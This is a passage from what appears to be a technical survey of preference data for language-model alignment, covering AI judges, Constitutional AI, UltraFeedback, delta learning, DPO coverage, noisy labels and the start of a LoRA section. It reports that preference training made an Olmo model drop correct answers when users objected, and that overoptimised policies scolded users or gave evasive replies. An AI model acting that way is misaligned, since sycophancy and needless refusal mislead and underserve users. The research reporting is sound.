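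For binary labels, the judge can score each response separately. Lee and colleagues asked the judge for a score from 1 to 10 and averaged the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each. A judge that gives probabilities of 0.2 to a 6, 0.5 to a 7 and 0.3 to an 8 produces a score of 7.1. A developer could then label every response that scores above 7 as desirable and train with KTO or BCO.

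The wording of the prompt slightly affects how often the judge model agrees with human annotators. When Lee and colleagues had the judge explain its reasoning before choosing, agreement on summaries rose from 76.1% to 77.5%. Adding examples of good judgements had a less consistent effect. Two examples raised agreement on harmlessness from 69.4% to 72.1%, but adding eight to a more detailed prompt for summaries lowered it from 77.4% to 69.8%.

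### Constitutional AI

Anthropic first used AI feedback on a large scale to make a model harmless. Its earlier assistant, trained on human comparisons, often gave evasive replies to sensitive questions. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human harmlessness labels with labels from a model guided by 16 written principles. Under one principle, the model chooses the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

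The first stage was a form of SFT. A model trained only to be helpful responded to a prompt designed to elicit a harmful response, criticised its response according to a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model first recommended an app, then rewrote its response to explain that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy. The researchers collected four successive revisions for each of 182,831 prompts. People had written about 42,000 of these prompts, and a model had written the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions and on ordinary helpful responses. The critiques were sometimes wrong, and for the largest models, asking for a revision without a critique worked almost as well.

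In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each prompt, and another model chose the less harmful one according to a randomly selected principle. The team combined these 182,831 AI comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a reward model on both sets, and then applied reinforcement learning.

Using the judge's probabilities as labels worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1. When the judge reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so they were limited to between 0.4 and 0.6. A probability of 0.99, for example, became 0.6. Without this limit, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

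Crowdworkers found the 52-billion-parameter model less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human harmlessness labels, and it was almost never evasive. But the comparison favoured the AI labels because these crowdworkers were told to prefer responses that explained their objections. The annotators who produced the human labels had simply chosen the more or less harmful response, which rewarded evasion. Some of the improvement therefore came from better instructions and might also have appeared with new human labels. The practical advantage of AI labels is that a team can rewrite a principle and relabel the whole dataset without hiring anyone.

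The method was still subject to overoptimisation. After too much training, the policy scolded users or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

### AI labels compared with human labels

Lee and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They trained one reward model on human labels and another on AI labels for the same tasks, then used each to train a policy with reinforcement learning. The judge was the largest version of Google's PaLM 2 and the policy was the smallest. Human raters evaluated the results:

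| Measure | SFT | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to those of the SFT model | – | 73% | 71% |
| The same, corrected for length | – | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful responses preferred to those of the SFT model | – | 64% | 63% |
| Responses rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The only statistically significant difference between the two kinds of label was in harmlessness. At 2023 prices, an AI label cost about six cents, less than a tenth of the estimated cost of a human label.

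Lee and colleagues found that policies trained with AI labels and with human labels were equally good at summaries and helpful dialogue, even though the reward model trained on AI labels was worse at predicting human choices. Its accuracy was 74.2% on summaries and 67.8% on helpfulness, compared with 79.3% and 76.0% for the one trained on human labels. The AI judge agreed with annotators on 78% of summary comparisons, while annotators agree with one another on 73% to 77%. The judge's figure is slightly inflated because the researchers tested it only on comparisons where the annotator had been very confident.

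A judge doesn't have to be larger than the policy. With the smallest PaLM 2 as the judge, agreement with people fell to 62.7%, but human raters still preferred the resulting policy's summaries to the SFT model's 68% of the time. In another test, the judge was a copy of the starting model and scored responses directly during reinforcement learning. Raters preferred the trained policy's helpful responses to the starting model's 66% of the time. A model can therefore improve from its own judgements, probably because recognising a good response is easier than writing one.

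### UltraFeedback and Zephyr

Both of those projects kept their models private. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a large public dataset for general chat. For each of 63,967 prompts, four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 each wrote a response. GPT-4 scored the four responses together, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using written descriptions of each score. It also had to justify its scores.

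The pool included models of different sizes from the same family, so similar writing styles would appear in both good and bad responses. Otherwise, a policy could learn to imitate the style of the strongest model without improving its answers.

The researchers checked GPT-4's preferences against those of three student annotators on 400 comparisons. Ties were allowed, so random guessing would agree a third of the time. GPT-4 agreed with an individual annotator 59.7% of the time on average, while the annotators agreed with one another about 56% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the three 68.6% of the time.

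*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) turned the scores into preference pairs and trained Mistral 7B on them with DPO. The chosen response in each pair was the one with the highest average score, and the rejected response was picked at random from the other three. Training took two to four hours on 16 GPUs. The final model scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, against 6.86 for Llama 2 Chat 70B, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human feedback.

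To see what the preferences contributed, Tunstall and colleagues tried several combinations, with a single pass over the data for each stage:

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then SFT on the top-rated responses | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

Training the model to imitate the top-rated responses made it worse, while training it to favor them over lower-rated ones improved its MT-Bench score. The gain on AlpacaEval was well within the standard error of 1.2 points. GPT-4 also graded the responses on both benchmarks, so a policy that had learned to produce responses GPT-4 rates highly would score well whether or not people preferred them. Zephyr remained much weaker than the leading proprietary models in mathematics and coding.

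### Learning from two weak models

Later datasets kept the same basic design. *Tulu 3* (2024) updated the pool of models, added responses from the model being trained, and used GPT-4o to rate every response on the same four qualities. The obvious assumption behind this design is that the chosen responses should be as good as possible.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that the difference in quality between the two responses matters more. They first tested a trivial feature, the number of bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 per response. SFT on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings was chosen over one with two raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Reversing the pairs reduced it to 1.1. In both cases, DPO moved the average in the preferred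 direction, past the number of headings in either response.

They then applied the idea to the full Tülu 3 recipe. They kept its 271,000 prompts and its 8-billion-parameter SFT model but replaced all the preference pairs. A small model wrote every chosen response and an even smaller one from the same family wrote every rejected response, so no judge was needed. These are the results after DPO:

| Preference data | Average of 11 benchmarks | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Average of the other ten |
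|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 57.2 | 12.2 | 61.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 15.8 | 63.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 24.9 | 64.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 36.1 | 66.1 |
| Tülu 3 pool with GPT-4o as judge | 63.0 | 32.8 | 66.1 |

Data from the best pair of small models performed about as well as the original data. It scored slightly higher on the chat benchmark and had the same average on the other ten. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 57.5 on these benchmarks, about the same as the model it helped to improve. Generating the responses took about 6% of the computing used for the original data, and not using GPT-4o saved roughly $10,000.

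When GPT-4o relabelled the same pairs, it preferred the larger model's response in 80.5% of them, which changed nearly a fifth of the labels. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, close to the score from the original labels.

The method needs a large enough difference in quality between the two responses. Geng and colleagues tested all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and found that results improved until the average gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one made the policy worse. In those runs, training lowered the probability of both responses, even though both were much better than what the policy could write.

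### Why the difference can be enough

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for simple classifiers, each represented by a direction in a high-dimensional space. A classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the true one. For example, if the student is right 75% of the time and the two teachers 67% and 60% of the time, their cosines with the true direction are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3.

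Training moves the student along the difference between the teachers. Both are worse than the student, but their difference still has a component of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 in the true direction. The rest of the difference is error, and the student improves if

(0.5 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.7²) > 0.7 × (overlap between this error and the student's own)

The left side is 0.102, so the overlap must be below about 0.146. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so the overlap is usually small. Training must also stop before the student learns the teachers' errors. Language models trained on similar text may share more errors than random classifiers do, so the proof explains how the method can work but does not guarantee that it will.

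### What else the difference teaches

Olmo 3 adopted the pairing method but not the weak teachers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the DPO data for its 7-billion-parameter chat model. In 125,000 pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. In another 125,000, GPT-4.1 selected the responses from a pool generated by 23 open models. The remaining 10,000 were longer conversations. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports that SmolLM3, another open model, also used pairs labelled without a judge.

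Blank and colleagues found that training on these pairs unintentionally made the Olmo model more likely to abandon correct answers when a user objected. They asked models 1,000 factual questions that all the models could answer correctly, then had the user object, in 11 different ways, that the answer was wrong. The Olmo model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO on the full dataset. When trained only on the Qwen pairs, it switched 35% of the time. Training only on the GPT-judged pairs raised the rate less than half as much as training on the full dataset.

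The cause was a difference between the two Qwen models that was unrelated to the quality the developers wanted. Qwen3 32B gave in to such objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses, the rate at which the trained model gave in fell to 0.6%. They also trained 15 models on data from different pairs of teachers, and the log of the ratio between the teachers' rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the students' rates. KTO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO transferred the behaviour at least as strongly as DPO did.

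The pairs looked harmless. Users made a factual correction in only 11 conversations in the dataset, and the model never wrongly gave in. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples had little effect because the signal was spread thinly across the whole dataset.

Formatting can transfer in the same way. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a single feature, such as the use of bullet points, predicts which response was chosen when the same two models write every pair:

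accuracy = ½ + ½ × |share of chosen responses with the feature − share of rejected responses with it|

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone identify the chosen response 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same models doesn't help, because the new pairs have the same difference in formatting. On mathematics prompts, a simple classifier given only formatting features separated the chosen and rejected responses perfectly for one pair of models and fairly well for another.

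Curci and colleagues got much worse results than Geng and colleagues. They trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that averaged 38.8% on four benchmarks after SFT. The original data, from many models and an AI judge, raised that average by 4.8 points, while data from a single pair of models lowered it by 0.1 points across the pairs they tried. Geng and colleagues had used Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B to raise the average of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from 50.0 to 55.0, as much as the original OLMo 2 data did. Curci and colleagues didn't test that pair. They did test Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, the pair behind Olmo 3's data, so a large gap in ability isn't enough to ensure success.

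Using more models helped somewhat, even without a judge. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score and always preferred the response from the higher tier. For Gemma 2 2B, the average gain rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points. Two Qwen models also improved, but Mistral 7B did not. All four still did much worse than with judged data, so a judge seems worth using when the alternative is a fixed rule about which model is better.

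Findings also differ on which losses can use pairs from two fixed models. Melikidze and colleagues found that such pairs worked well only with DPO, whereas Geng and colleagues also had success with SimPO.

### Faults of judge models

An AI judge's preference can depend on the order in which it sees the responses. Lee and colleagues showed each pair to PaLM 2 in both orders and counted how often it chose the same position twice. The largest version did this for 18% of pairs, the middle one for 21% and the smallest for 56%. In these cases, the largest nearly always chose the first response and the other two nearly always chose the second, so a fixed correction for the first position would not work for every judge. Averaging the results from both orders corrects for either bias. If a judge gives 90% to whichever response comes first, the average is 50%, and the pair has no influence on which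 response the reward model favours. Because this happened with more than half of the smallest PaLM 2's pairs, a larger judge could cost less per useful label.

AI judges share people's preference for longer responses, which accounted for part of DPO's apparent gains on AlpacaEval. Using a judge can still be better than using none. In the judged dataset that Curci and colleagues started from, the chosen response was longer in 55% of pairs, compared with 82% when Qwen3 4B's response was always chosen over Qwen3 0.6B's. As with human data, the remedies are to compare responses of similar length or to use a loss that corrects for length.

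**Related models.** Tunstall and colleagues warn that GPT-4 favours models trained on its own output, though they don't measure by how much. This bias could have affected UltraFeedback, because GPT-4 was both the judge and one of the 17 models in the pool. Cui and colleagues' evaluation gives a partial check. They trained a chat model using GPT-4's feedback and had three kinds of judge compare it with older OpenAI models on the same 266 pairs. Its average win rate was 67.3% according to GPT-4, 64.3% according to people and 76.1% according to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. GPT-4 therefore didn't rate the model it had helped to train unusually highly, but Claude's higher figure could mean that GPT-4 was biased towards the OpenAI models in the comparison. It is safest to exclude the judge's model family from the pool and to evaluate the trained policy with a different judge or with people. The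 GPT-judged half of Olmo 3's data meets the first condition.

**Facts and reasoning.** An AI judge that can't solve a problem may prefer a wrong answer that sounds more convincing. On coding, mathematics and logic questions, GPT-4 gave Cui and colleagues' model more losses and fewer ties than human raters did. When an expert worked out the correct answers, the results closely matched the human ratings. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 19 questions, and GPT-4 has long been surpassed, so the size of the error is weak evidence about current judges. Developers can still address the problem by using questions with known answers, which Cui and colleagues included partly to make honesty easier to judge. Where a program can check the answer, a developer doesn't need a judge's opinion.

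An average can hide large errors in opposite directions. GPT-4 and the human raters differed by only 3 points overall in that evaluation, but GPT-4 gave the model a win rate 11 points lower than people did on one set of prompts and almost 15 points higher on another.

### What people still have to do

Bai and colleagues informally chose 16 principles as criteria for their research, and say that a wider group of people should develop the principles for real use. The number of principles had little effect on harmlessness scores, but the wording mattered. When the policy became too harsh, the team rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the policy's behaviour seemed to improve. Wording also matters in the rubrics that AI graders use during reinforcement learning, because a mistake in a rubric affects every reward.

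People also need to check the labels. A sample of 400 comparisons, the number Cui and colleagues used, measures agreement to within about 5 percentage points, which is enough to reject a poor judge but not to choose between two good ones. Checking each type of prompt separately is worthwhile because the errors varied so much between types. For medicine, law and employment, Lee and colleagues recommend treating the judgements of carefully trained human experts as the standard.

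Labels that depend on contested values are harder to check because there may be no correct answer. If half of users want a frank reply to a question about a family quarrel and half want a gentle one, the AI model's labels will tend to favour one style because of its training or the wording of the criteria. Collecting 100,000 labels from the model reduces random error but doesn't remove this bias. A developer has to decide whose preference to follow, or collect labels from the people affected.

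### When AI labels are good enough

AI labels work best when one response is clearly better, the judge can tell why, and the responses come from many different models. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, even a crude rule was accurate enough because the quality gap between responses was large. Melikidze and colleagues matched or beat standard datasets with as little as a sixth of the labels by choosing pairs likely to differ greatly in quality.

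When the responses are close in quality, the label depends more on the judge's own preferences, and the policy learns those. Scoring the policy with the same judge can't reveal the problem, and neither can reading the training data if the unwanted signal is as diffuse as it was in Olmo 3. Blank and colleagues found the signal only by testing the trained model's behaviour. Comparing the two Qwen models that wrote the responses would have given a warning before training, because the difference between them was already large.

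## What makes a preference dataset useful

A preference dataset's usefulness depends on which responses it contains as well as on who judged them, because human and AI judges can compare only the responses they are shown. The choice of responses is especially important for methods such as DPO that train only on stored pairs.

### Coverage

A dataset covers a policy if it includes responses like those the policy is likely to generate. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO needs broader coverage than reinforcement learning with a reward model. They assume that the reference model generated the responses, that true rewards are bounded, and that annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. They also assume that the learned reward (for DPO, the implicit reward) is accurate on average over the reference model's responses.

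Global coverage means that there is some constant C for which

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C

for every possible policy and every response. Local coverage requires this only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Without global coverage, a DPO policy can satisfy the accuracy assumption and still have an infinite KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needs only local coverage, provided the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, because the best policy's KL divergence then can't exceed 2R/β.

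In the earlier toy case, where responses A and B had rewards of 1 and 0 and beta was 0.5, the best policy gives A a probability of 0.88 and B 0.12. Now add a third response, C, which is gibberish that the reference model never writes, so no annotator sees it. Suppose DPO leaves the implicit rewards of A and B both 0.05 too low, which makes each response about 10% less likely than it should be. The policy then gives A 0.80, B 0.11 and C the remaining probability, about 0.09. The difference between the implicit rewards of A and B is still correct, so more comparisons of A and B can't correct the error.

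Reinforcement learning would correct it, because the KL penalty applies to the policy's own samples. Suppose the reference model gives C a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. Each time the policy generated C, the penalty would be about 45, while the rewards only range from 0 to 1. DPO's guarantee technically holds for real language models, because they give every text some probability, but its constant is so large that the guarantee is useless.

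A dataset doesn't need to include every good response, because models generalise. In one simulation, Song and colleagues described 100 responses by 16 features and compared only 50 of them. DPO still raised the probability of the best response, which was not among those 50. When they repeated the test with 500 unrelated responses, DPO moved probability to responses of random quality outside the data.

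A partial remedy that needs no new labels is to keep the stored pairs but also sample responses from the policy during training, using them only to compute a KL penalty. When Song and colleagues added this penalty to DPO, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model's win rate on the Reddit summaries rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and its KL divergence fell from 69 to 49 nats. Training took 4 to 5 hours instead of 1 to 2. The model's results were still below those published for PPO, so coverage probably isn't the only advantage of reinforcement learning.

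### New responses in every round

In each round of iterative training, the current policy writes several responses to each prompt, a person or model judges them, and the policy trains on the resulting pairs. The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) describes one round of DPO on stored data followed by two rounds on new data. In the later rounds, the latest model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and a reward model formed one pair from them.

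There is a good deal of evidence that fresh responses help. Anthropic's weekly retraining and the WildReward experiments both supported this, and Song et al. cite two 2024 studies with similar conclusions (Tang et al.; Tajwar et al.).

However, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, found that the benefit depends on the model. They ran two rounds of DPO on three models, using either stored UltraFeedback responses or the model's own latest ones. A small preference model called PairRM labelled both kinds, so the labels followed the same standard. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length:

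| First round | Second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr (after SFT) | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Stored | None | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own | None | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Stored | Stored | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Stored | Own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own | Stored | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own | Own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama always gained more from its own responses than from stored ones. Zephyr did best with stored responses first and its own second. Phi-2 did slightly better with stored responses, though the differences are small enough that chance could explain some of them.

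Sun and colleagues argue that a weak model rarely writes a good response, so comparing its own attempts teaches it little about what makes one good. It first needs varied examples from other models. Once it can write good responses itself, quality matters more than variety. To test this, they trained Zephyr on responses written by Llama, which were better than the stored ones but less varied. In the first round, the Llama responses raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for the stored responses. In the second round, after Zephyr had been trained on stored data, the Llama responses raised its win rate by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for the stored responses.

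They also propose a simple check before each round, which is to sample two responses per prompt from the policy, compare each with two stored responses, and train on whichever source wins more often. Llama's own responses won 62% of these comparisons at the start, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%, which matches the results in the table. After a round of training on stored data, Zephyr's own responses won 66% of comparisons and were the better choice for the next round, as the check predicted. The check failed once, after Zephyr had trained on its own responses. Its new responses won 58% of comparisons, but it still gained more from stored data.

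This rule of thumb is useful, but it is based only on how good the responses are. The delta learning experiments showed that the difference between the two responses in a pair also matters.

### Filtering public datasets

A team that starts from public data can often improve it by removing pairs. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, audited five open preference datasets and built a smaller mixture, UltraMix, from them. They trained models with DPO under identical settings and averaged the scores over 14 benchmarks. The table leaves out two of the datasets, HelpSteer and a collection of code pairs, which raised Llama's average by less than half a point:

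| Preference data | Approximate number of pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 0 | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| ORPO mix | 40,000 | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,000 | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| TuluDPO | 272,000 | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix, first version | 170,000 | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| UltraMix, final version | 190,000 | 56.0 | 62.1 |

The first version included only pairs with a well-written prompt and a chosen response that an independent reward model scored above the rejected one. It also left out very easy prompts, duplicates and the lowest-scoring chosen responses. It was 37% smaller than TuluDPO. Llama's average score barely changed, but its programming and instruction-following scores fell. The filters had removed too many reasoning problems and requests for information.

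The team then added 17,000 mathematics and code pairs, followed by 3,000 information and reasoning pairs with slightly worse prompts. The last 3,000 alone raised Llama's average from 55.4 to 56.0, so filtering only for quality can skew the mix of tasks. Because the team chose these additions after seeing where the first version did badly, part of the gain may be specific to these benchmarks. UltraMix also beat TuluDPO when used to train six other models, but they were tested on the same benchmarks.

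### Choosing which pairs to label

When labels are expensive, it makes sense to choose the pairs before labeling them. In ActiveUltraFeedback, Melikidze and colleagues had 30 open models answer every prompt and used a group of small reward networks to predict each response's score. The spread of the predictions shows how uncertain each score is. They then had a judge model label one pair per prompt, and retrained the networks on those labels before using the new predictions to choose the next batch.

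One selection rule, DeltaUCB, picks the pair with the largest plausible gap in quality. Suppose the predicted scores are 1.0 ± 0.5 for response A, 0.2 ± 0.1 for B and 0.0 ± 0.6 for C. The largest plausible gap between A and B is 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.4, and between A and C it is 1.5 − (−0.6) = 2.1, so the judge compares A with C. Another rule, DRTS, draws a random score for each response from its predicted range and pairs the highest with the lowest.

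These are the gains in percentage points from training on the UltraFeedback prompts, first for an 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO and then for a reward model:

| Pairs chosen | Average of four benchmarks (DPO) | RewardBench 2 (reward model) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two responses likely to be the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| DRTS | 12.7 | 31.2 |
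| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 33.9 |

For DPO, choosing the pairs whose outcome was hardest to predict, a standard idea in active learning, worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Such pairs often contain two similar responses. Much of the gain from the two new rules came from AlpacaEval 2, where DRTS added 26 points, while it added about 5 points each in mathematics and instruction-following.

This approach needs fewer labels but not less computing, because all 30 models still have to answer every prompt. The advantage may disappear when all the responses come from one model. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used DPO to train models of up to 7 billion parameters on their own newly generated responses. It compared random pairs with pairs selected by taking the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. The selected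 pairs did not consistently improve win rate, and each cycle with selection took about 20 times as long. Selection did help Gemma 2B on harmlessness data, where the model lost much of its general ability in some runs with random pairs.

Oh and colleagues also show that poor labels can undo the benefit of fresh data. When a small, weak reward model labeled the data, the policy often won more than 90% of comparisons scored by that model, but its accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by over 10 points.

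In *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) present DOTA, a method that reduces the computation needed for generation by choosing prompts before the model answers them. They argue that a large gap between two reward scores doesn't make a pair useful if the policy has already learned that preference, so DOTA estimates how large a gradient each pair would produce. In online training the policy stays close to the reference model, so the estimate can leave the reference model out and needs only one pass of the current policy. DOTA cut total computation by a factor of three on Llama 3 8B and two smaller Qwen3 models, with results comparable to training on every prompt.

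### How many pairs are enough

For DPO on a model of about 8 billion parameters, 5,000 to 10,000 well-chosen pairs can be enough. In Melikidze and colleagues' experiments, that many pairs chosen with DRTS or DeltaUCB beat 60,000 random ones. Without careful selection, Djuhera and colleagues' models gained an average of 1 to 2 points from 40,000 to 60,000 pairs, and 3 to 4 points from about 270,000. The larger dataset also covered more kinds of task, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

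Training a reward model takes more pairs. Melikidze and colleagues needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match a reward model trained on a full dataset. Randomly chosen pairs did fairly well, which suggests that variety among the pairs matters more for a reward model than large quality gaps within them. A reward model has to score whatever the policy generates, including responses of similar quality.

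### Wrong labels

People often disagree about which response is better. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato et al., 2025) reports a Fleiss kappa of 0.47 among four annotators who judged the same 100 items. Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If annotators pick the first and second response equally often, a kappa of 0.47 means that two annotators agree about 74% of the time, which is similar to the rate in the InstructGPT project.

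Public datasets also contain many doubtful labels. In four of the five datasets that Djuhera and colleagues audited, the reward model's ranking matched the recorded choice in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Some of the mismatches must be the reward model's mistakes, and others involve nearly identical responses.

Random errors weaken a preference without reversing it, as long as they affect fewer than half the labels. Suppose people prefer response A 95% of the time, but one label in five gets flipped by accident. A then wins 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77% of the recorded comparisons, and the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of 1.21 instead of 2.94. Finding out which response people prefer also takes roughly 1 / (1 − 2 × 0.2)² = 2.8 times as many labels.

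Two changes to the DPO loss allow for this. Let e be the share of flipped labels, L the loss with the recorded label and L′ the loss with the label reversed:

conservative DPO: (1 − e) × L + e × L′

robust DPO: ((1 − e) × L − e × L′) / (1 − 2e)

For the bread responses at a margin of 0.5, L is 0.474 and L′ is 0.974. With e at 0.2, the conservative loss is 0.574 and the robust loss is 0.307. The conservative loss for a pair is lowest at a margin of 1.39, so training stops widening the margin at that point, even if the true preference is much stronger. The robust loss corrects for flipped labels on average. A correctly labelled pair has a loss of 0.307 and a flipped one 1.141, and weighting these by 80% and 20% gives 0.474, the loss without errors. But for a single pair the robust loss keeps falling as the margin grows, which can make overfitting worse.

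Both corrections require an estimate of e and assume that errors are random. If annotators consistently favour longer responses, their errors are systematic, and neither a larger dataset nor these losses will remove them. KTO doesn't need an estimate of e, but it can't remove systematic errors either.

It is hard to say how much wrong labels harm real training runs. Djuhera and colleagues conclude that pairs in the wrong order reduce performance, but filtering by reward alone didn't produce their best results. Relabelling the delta learning pairs with GPT-4o made little difference, perhaps because the label matters little when two responses are close in quality.

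### Noise, ties and different groups of people

Disagreement isn't always error. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe three situations in which A and B each win half of the comparisons:

| Situation | Same person asked twice | With a "no preference" option |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses at random | Gives the same answer half the time | Nobody uses it |
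| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | Always gives the same answer | Nobody uses it |
| Everyone sees a tie but has to choose | Gives the same answer half the time | Everyone uses it |

Annotators may disagree about which of two responses is better because they choose randomly, because they belong to two groups with different preferences, or because the responses are equally good. Developers can't distinguish these causes from a dataset that contains only anonymous forced choices, however many labels it has. The distinction matters because they need to average random choices, might need to give the two groups different answers, and should count neither response as better in a tie.

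Asking the same person twice separates stable differences between people from noise. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

persistent disagreement = 2 × (disagreement between two people − disagreement of one person with themselves)

where the result runs from 0 to 1. If two people disagree on 45% of comparisons and the same person gives a different answer 15% of the time, persistent disagreement is 0.6. A "no preference" option measures ties directly. A developer needs both to tell the three situations apart.

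The tests used only simulated data, with 512 ordinary labels for each question, whereas most preference datasets have one. A team with real data could average over many questions, which would show how much of the disagreement is persistent but not which prompts cause it. People may also remember their first answer, which would make their preferences look more stable than they are.

Recording who made each judgement also helps. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that standard estimators can't use anonymous comparisons to measure how much people's preferences vary. Two judgements from the same person are enough to solve this problem, even if they concern different prompts.

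Comparisons of three responses can also reveal groups of annotators that pairwise comparisons can't. Suppose half of the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, just as it would if half ranked them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. But B is everyone's second choice in the first case and A is in the second, so the best compromise is different. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) summarises work by Chidambaram and colleagues that makes the general argument for three-way feedback.

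### Marking parts of a response

CH-Wang and colleagues asked annotators to explain their judgements rather than make more of them. The annotators chose the better of two long responses by Llama 3.1 8B to questions about documents. They also highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons from a list. For the bread question, someone might highlight "Fridges are dry" and mark it as inaccurate.

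Llama then rewrote each response one disliked passage at a time, using the annotator's comments. A response with four disliked passages produces a chain of five versions, and each rewrite forms a preference pair with the version before it. The 277 responses contained 1,303 disliked passages and so produced 1,303 pairs. Annotating two responses took 455 seconds on average, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a plain comparison, because annotators spent most of the time reading.

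Four people then compared the trained models' responses to 40 new prompts. These are the resulting Elo scores:

| Training data | Number of pairs | Elo score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1383 |
| SFT on the final rewrites | 0 | 1377 |
| Plain comparisons | 277 | 1465 |
| Original response and first edit | 277 | 1525 |
| Original response and final rewrite | 277 | 1612 |
| Sample of the step-by-step edits | 277 | 1620 |
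| All step-by-step edits | 1,303 | 1634 |

The 169-point gap between plain comparisons and all the edits corresponds to winning about 73% of the time. It is only just statistically significant, because the people made only 263 comparisons across all the models. The differences among the last three rows could easily be due to chance, so the extra pairs may have added little. The edits seem to have helped because the chosen response fixed specific faults in the rejected one, whereas in an ordinary pair each response is usually better in some ways and worse in others.

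Pairs that differ by a single edit are also the most prone to likelihood displacement, and CH-Wang and colleagues found that DPO on the step-by-step edits could make the model's output degenerate. They instead used APO-down, a related loss that suits very similar pairs. They didn't test rewrites based on the model's own criticism, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the human highlights and how much from rewriting alone.

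## Training with low-rank adapters

Full training updates every weight in the model. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced the method in *LoRA* (2021) and noted that it works with any training objective. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), for example, uses the same adapter configuration for DPO, PPO, SimPO, ORPO and KTO.

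### How an adapter stores the update

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices that multiply the vectors passing through the network. If W₀ is one of these matrices, LoRA replaces it with

W = W₀ + (α / r) × B × A

Training changes only A and B. If W₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and the adapter has rank r, then B is 4,096 × r and A is r × 4,096.

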